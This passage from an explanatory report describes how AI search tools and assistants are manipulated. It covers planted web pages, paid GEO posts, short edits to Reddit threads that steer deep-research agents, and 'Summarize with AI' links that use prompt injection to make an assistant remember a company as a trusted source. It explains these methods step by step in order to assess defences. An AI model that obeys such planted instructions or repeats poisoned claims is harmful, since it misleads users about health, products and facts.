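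Trail of Bits recommends that a service delete its copy as soon as a source disappears. It adds that the service also needs its own reviewers, because a forum's moderators may not share the service's standards. Trail of Bits bases this advice on reasoning and did not measure whether it reduces false answers. Ex Libris's guide to the assistant does not specify how quickly a record disappears after a repository deletes the paper. A library could ask for a removal deadline in its contract.

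Logs would help a vendor find everyone who had received an answer based on a false document. The usage data that Ex Libris lists for libraries includes counts of searches, clicks and thumbs-down ratings, but not a record of which five documents were used for each answer. A rise in thumbs-down ratings might indicate a problem but not its cause. Keeping the document identifiers for each answer would make it possible to investigate, although the library would need to protect readers' privacy, for example by storing the identifiers without readers' names.

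Finally, a library can ask the vendor for the right to test the assistant. It would need the vendor's help to plant a harmless test document, because the assistant doesn't search local collections. The daily search limit could also interrupt a large test. None of the studies or vendor documents described here mentions a contract that includes this right, so its value is untested.

A library can test an assistant with retracted papers without planting any documents, but a small sample can give false reassurance. If an assistant handled 15 randomly chosen retracted papers correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level. With 60 papers and no failures, the upper limit would drop to about 5%. The library should ask each question more than once, since in Hammer's study, repeating a question changed whether Consensus answered correctly in about a quarter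 of cases.

The library should also test for missing answers. In a comment on Birkhoff's article, a librarian reported that an AI search assistant found nothing about the Tulsa race massacre, although the ordinary search returned results. The vendor blamed its AI provider's content filter. A reader could not have distinguished the missing results from the effect of a successful demotion attack.

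## False web pages and hidden instructions in AI search

Google's AI Overviews, ChatGPT and similar tools search the open web, where anyone can publish. In February 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested how easily he could change their answers. According to eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026), he spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". He ranked himself first, based on his performance at a made-up South Dakota championship. The rest of the list mixed invented reporters with real ones who had agreed to take part.

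Within 24 hours, AI Overviews, Google's Gemini chatbot and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking. Gemini reproduced the text almost word for word, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. The tools sometimes warned that the article might be a joke. Germain then added a line saying that it was not satire, which seemed to stop the warnings, as Landymore reports in *It’s Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People*. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, perhaps because it assessed the page better or perhaps just because it was slower to find it.

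The test took place on live services, but one demonstration isn't enough to estimate a success rate. The test probably misled hardly anyone, since Google's search data showed no public interest in the subject.

Gizmodo later found that Google's answer no longer named Germain and that ChatGPT dismissed the story as fake. This doesn't show that the companies had fixed the underlying weakness, because by then the BBC and others had written about the hoax, and a search would also find pages explaining that the ranking was false. Google's answer mentioned a case of misinformation about a hot-dog-eating reporter.

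### Why obscure questions are easy targets

An AI search tool searches the web for information that its model did not learn in training. No genuine source ranks technology journalists by how many hot dogs they can eat, so Germain's page had no competition, unlike most planted passages in laboratory tests of corpus poisoning. The article's title also closely matched the question, which would have helped the search step find it.

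Voting among several pages would not help with such a question, because only one of them has an answer. The system has to either repeat that answer or report that it found no reliable one.

In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says that AI is good at questions such as what Plato's main ideas were, because many sources agree on the answer. He advises more caution with product recommendations, recent news and local businesses. People often ask about these topics and may spend money based on the answers.

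Germain also found advertising in AI answers. Some answers described a brand of cannabis gummies as "free from side effects", and answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey came from press releases promoting the clinics. These examples don't show how often advertising reaches AI answers or how many people it has harmed.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to copy the hoax with an article that put her first in a supposed later contest in Paris, but the AI tool still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because the BBC article and several blog posts had repeated his claim. If so, even pages that called the claim false may have helped keep it in the answers.

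AI Overviews reach over 2 billion users, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). The researchers submitted 55,393 trending searches to Google in March and April 2026. The sites that AI Overviews cited were more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results, so Germain's website was probably not a typical source. But trending searches usually have plenty of genuine sources, so the study is weaker evidence about obscure searches. Nearly 30% of the cited sites did not appear on the first page, so a false page may be able to reach an AI answer without ranking well in ordinary search.

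### A made-up concept on ten AI search tools

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a larger test in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. It covers four tools that mainly serve the English-language web (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) and six that mainly serve the Chinese-language web (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao). The study received attention in October 2026 through Southern's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (2026).

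To find the sites that each tool cited most, the researchers first asked every tool the same 120 questions in March 2026 and collected 17,211 citations. Each tool's 20 most-cited sites accounted for between 20.5% (DeepSeek) and 70.8% (Wenxin) of its citations. On average, about eight of a tool's ten most-cited sites accepted posts from ordinary users.

They then tried to open accounts and post on 22 platforms. Fifteen had low or moderate barriers to both. Reddit, the site that Google AI and Grok cited most, was harder to use because it required a reputation score to post and was strict about deleting posts.

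In April, they published 27 articles, one on each of three topics on each of nine sites: Baijiahao, CSDN, Douyin, Medium, SMZDM, Sohu, WeChat, YouTube and Zhihu. The topics were:

- the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented method for preventing cavitation in fuel tanks in very low gravity
- whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, with an invented statistic about how much of their work it already does
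- an invented split keyboard that supposedly reduces pressure on the wrists

Each article contained made-up names and figures, called markers, so the researchers could recognise its claims in an answer. They asked all ten tools five questions about each topic every day for a week.

Of the 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited one of the articles and 7.5% contained a marker. Eight tools cited the protocol articles within the week, but only three cited the programmer articles and three cited the keyboard articles. All four English-language tools cited the protocol articles, only Perplexity among them cited the programmer articles, and none cited the keyboard articles.

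The table shows the results for the protocol. It leaves out answers from before the day on which a tool first cited an article.

| Tool | Answers counted | Cited an article | Contained a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 35 | 86% | 66% |
| Grok | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Kimi | 20 | 65% | 50% |
| Wenxin | 25 | 64% | 48% |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 35% | 10% |
| Google AI | 33 | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 35 | 37% | 0% |
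| Yuanbao | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek and Qwen | – | Never | – |

Counting only from the first citation makes the attack look more successful than it was over the whole week. Counted this way, the tools cited the articles in 63% of answers about the protocol, 19% of those about programmers and 36% of those about the keyboard. If the 1,004 answers were split about evenly between the topics, the rates for the full week were roughly 39%, 5% and 9%.

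An AI search tool can also cite a false article without repeating its claims. Google AI cited the protocol articles in almost half of the counted answers but included a marker in only two. Perplexity cited them 13 times without repeating a marker. As in the PoisonedRAG tests, an answer may contain a false claim without endorsing it. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were persuasive.

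### Why the other topics mostly failed

The programmer articles had to compete with a large existing debate. The keyboard result is harder to explain because the keyboard, like the protocol, was new to the web. But the questions about it included comparisons and buying advice, and a tool could find many pages about real keyboards for those. The researchers warn that they can't isolate one cause because the topics differed in several ways.

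An attacker who invents a name can avoid competition, but people won't search for the name until they have heard of it. The 39% for the protocol is therefore a poor guide to how easily a company could get its product into answers about the best keyboard, though it may be more relevant when someone sees an advertisement for an unfamiliar product and asks an AI tool whether it is any good.

The researchers tried ten more invented subjects, including a snack shop, a television show and a theme park. They published one article about each on three sites that had worked well before. For nine of the ten subjects, at least one answer cited an article or contained a marker. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited the articles and 28.8% included a marker.

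Citation rates ranged from 0% to 58% depending on the subject. DeepSeek again cited nothing. The attack failed completely only for a scented storage box, apparently because the tools misread its name, so that failure is little evidence that the other tools can resist the attack.

### The choice of site and the effect of deletion

To test the choice of site, the researchers wrote pairs of articles about five little-known travel destinations. They put one article of each pair on a site the tools often cited and the other on a site the tools rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first in all five cases. The most successful of the other sites needed 20 articles to get any result. Forty articles on a self-hosted WordPress blog produced no citations within a week.

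Germain, by contrast, needed only one article on his own website. Search engines may have trusted his site more than a new blog because he is an established journalist. The blog also had to compete with some genuine pages, because the travel destinations were real places.

Publishing more articles on a preferred site seemed to increase citations, but with diminishing returns. The researchers published between one and 20 articles about each of six invented products on Sohu, a Chinese news and publishing site. The product with one article received 24 citations and the product with 20 received 128. Each product had a different number of articles, so some of the difference in citations could be due to the products themselves.

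The researchers deleted all 27 original articles on the 11th day. Citations fell but did not stop, and Doubao was still citing the deleted protocol articles when the test ended four days later. Google Scholar similarly kept counting references from papers that had disappeared.

### Buying a place in an AI answer

Companies now sell generative engine optimisation (GEO), which aims to make a client more visible in AI answers, as search engine optimisation does in search results. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers. Most offered to monitor AI answers or write content, and three advertised posting content across several sites. Much of this may be ordinary marketing, and the researchers did not verify the providers' claims.

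They bought one service, paying a provider $14 to promote an invented medical-sounding imaging technique called PedoSAT. The provider published 13 posts on five Chinese sites within 28 minutes of payment. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated some of its invented terms.

The purchase resembles the trade in fake reviews, but the manipulation may be even harder to detect for someone reading an AI answer. A shopper can read suspicious reviews side by side. Here, the posts came from accounts that had previously posted unrelated commercial content, which a reader would notice only by opening the source and looking up its author. The researchers suggest that sites look for such sudden changes of subject, but they did not test a detector. One purchase also can't show how often these services work.

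### A false medical claim and a 13-word edit

The Fudan researchers avoided health topics so as not to harm anyone. Lasso Security, a company that studies attacks on AI systems, used a fabricated medical claim in a study published in June 2026. CloudTweaks' *Mapping the Attack Surface* (2026), an interview with Lasso researcher Eliya Saban, describes the attack as ordinary content optimisation on a normal-looking website, with no hidden code or prompt injection. In some cases, the claim appeared in AI answers 98% of the time.

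That is the best result, so it does not show how likely false medical claims are to succeed in general. It also counts manipulated answers, not people who acted on them. Underhill's *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (2026) likewise describes the attack as a manipulation of public web content, so the attacker does not need access to the AI system.

An attacker may not need their own website. In May 2026, Tingwei Zhang, Harold Triedman and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell Tech published a study of deep-research agents, which run many searches and combine the results into a report. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes their finding that adding as few as 13 words to a page on a site such as Reddit, Quora or Wikipedia could change what the agents recommend. The planted recommendation appeared in 38% to 51% of sessions, according to Truelogic's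 *Google Extends Spam Enforcement to AI-Generated Answers; Cornell Research Reveals Detection Challenge*.

This attack uses a page that the agent is already likely to read. For many topics, the agents relied on a small, predictable set of user-written pages. An attacker can therefore add a sentence to a popular discussion instead of trying to make a new page popular, and that sentence may affect the answers to many related questions.

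The 38% to 51% figures come only from three open-source systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The researchers also examined which user-written pages OpenAI's and Gemini's deep-research tools cited, but did not try to manipulate those tools. According to Search Engine Land, such a test would have required them to publish altered content on the open web. The commercial tools may have the same weakness.

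### Links that ask an assistant to remember a company

A false web page can affect anyone who asks the right question. Another method tries to influence one person's assistant for a long time. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot can save information about a user and draw on it in later conversations. Microsoft found companies trying to add themselves to these saved memories through buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The method works like this:

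1. A company puts the button beside an article on its website.
2. The link behind the button opens the reader's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in.
3. The prompt asks for a summary, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.
4. If the assistant saves this, it may favour the company when the reader asks for advice weeks later.

This is prompt injection, like the instructions some authors hid in preprints. It affects only one person's results, like the false viewing histories researchers planted in YouTube accounts, and deleting the saved entry should undo it.

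Over 60 days, Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All came from real businesses, one of which sold security products. Ready-made code and website plugins had made the buttons easy to add.

These figures count attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many people clicked the links, how often an assistant saved the instruction, or whether any recommendation changed. Its example of a finance chief who chooses a supplier because of a planted memory is fictional. The number of prompts is also a poor measure of scale, since one prompt could have appeared in a single email or in thousands. The sample came from email, so it would miss any button whose link nobody had emailed.

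Microsoft defends its own products by filtering known patterns of prompt injection, separating the user's instructions from outside content, monitoring for new attacks, and letting users see and delete what Copilot has saved. It reports that in several cases it could no longer reproduce manipulation that had worked before. It gives no figures for how many attempts the filters stop or how many harmless prompts they block.

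Separating instructions from outside content may be less useful with this kind of link than with a web page. The link puts the company's words where the user normally types, so the system could treat them as the user's own request. An assistant could ask for confirmation before saving anything from a pre-filled prompt, but Microsoft does not list this among its safeguards.

The memory controls help only if users check them, and a reader who just wanted a summary has little reason to suspect that the assistant also saved an instruction. Microsoft therefore advises organisations to search their email and chat messages for links that point to AI assistants and contain phrases such as "trusted source". This search can show who may have clicked a link, but someone still has to check whether that person's assistant saved the instruction.

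### Poisoning as protest

Some people spread false information without trying to sell anything. The Reddit group r/poison, created in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members discuss data poisoning and the programs that collect web content for AI companies, and post false stories for those programs to find.

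In one coordinated effort, posts falsely claimed that US President Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026. For some time, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary repeated this claim to people who asked whether he was dead. The Tom's Guide article *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* also reported the error, which DuckDuckGo appears to have corrected.

News outlets do not normally publish articles saying that someone is still alive, so a false report of a sudden event can face little direct contradiction, even when it concerns someone as famous as Trump. The original post made the obviously absurd claim that Trump had caught rabies from the vice president, who had supposedly died at the age of 205. DuckDuckGo's summary left out the details that would have shown readers it was a joke.

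Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group, which it called r/poisonai, because the posts were clearly satire. That reasoning holds for people who read the posts on Reddit, but not for people who see only a summary elsewhere.

### Google's new policy and the problem of enforcement

By late May 2026, Google had extended its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine, as Ticong reported in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (2026). Google released a spam update on June 24. It does not appear to have published how many pages it has penalised for manipulating AI answers, or whether the answers have improved.

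Liu and colleagues ran their main tests in March and April, before these changes, so the results can't show whether the policy works. They could serve as a baseline for repeat tests. The policy covers only Google's own search, so the other nine tools would be a useful comparison. If citations of planted articles fell on Google AI but not elsewhere, the policy would be a likely explanation.

Southern's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (2026) cites the Cornell Tech study as a reason to expect enforcement to be difficult. Search engines usually deal with spam by ranking a page or site lower or removing it. That could work against a company that fills its own website with false claims, because it would lose visitors. It works less well against 13 words added to a long Reddit discussion. Removing the discussion would also remove what everyone else wrote, and the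 person who added the words may have no website to penalise.

Moderators on Reddit or Wikipedia could delete a planted recommendation without losing the rest of the page, but they would first have to recognise a short, ordinary-sounding passage as planted. After an early version of the Cornell study appeared, several online communities reported posts intended to manipulate AI answers and changed how they moderate. According to Truelogic, the researchers found no reliable defence that preserved the quality of the results.

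Reddit says its recent improvements block 23 million views of spam a day, have caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments, and have reduced users' exposure to spam by 20%. These figures cover spam in general and do not show how many of the posts were aimed at AI tools, or how many such posts Reddit missed.

Liu and colleagues suggest that AI search tools should draw on a wider range of sites, give less weight to very new posts by ordinary users, and warn readers when an answer depends on such posts. They did not test any of these ideas. Giving less weight to new posts would make a tool slower to pick up genuine news, and drawing on a wider range of sites could worsen answers to specialised questions that only a few sites cover well.

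*Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) reports more promising results for defences against ordinary-looking web pages written to spread false information through AI search. Existing safeguards were largely ineffective, but a simple defence substantially reduced the attacks' success and made the answers only slightly less useful. This does not necessarily contradict the Cornell findings. A defence has much more text to analyse when a whole page is written to mislead than when one misleading sentence appears in a genuine discussion, and a benchmark result may not carry over to a live search service.
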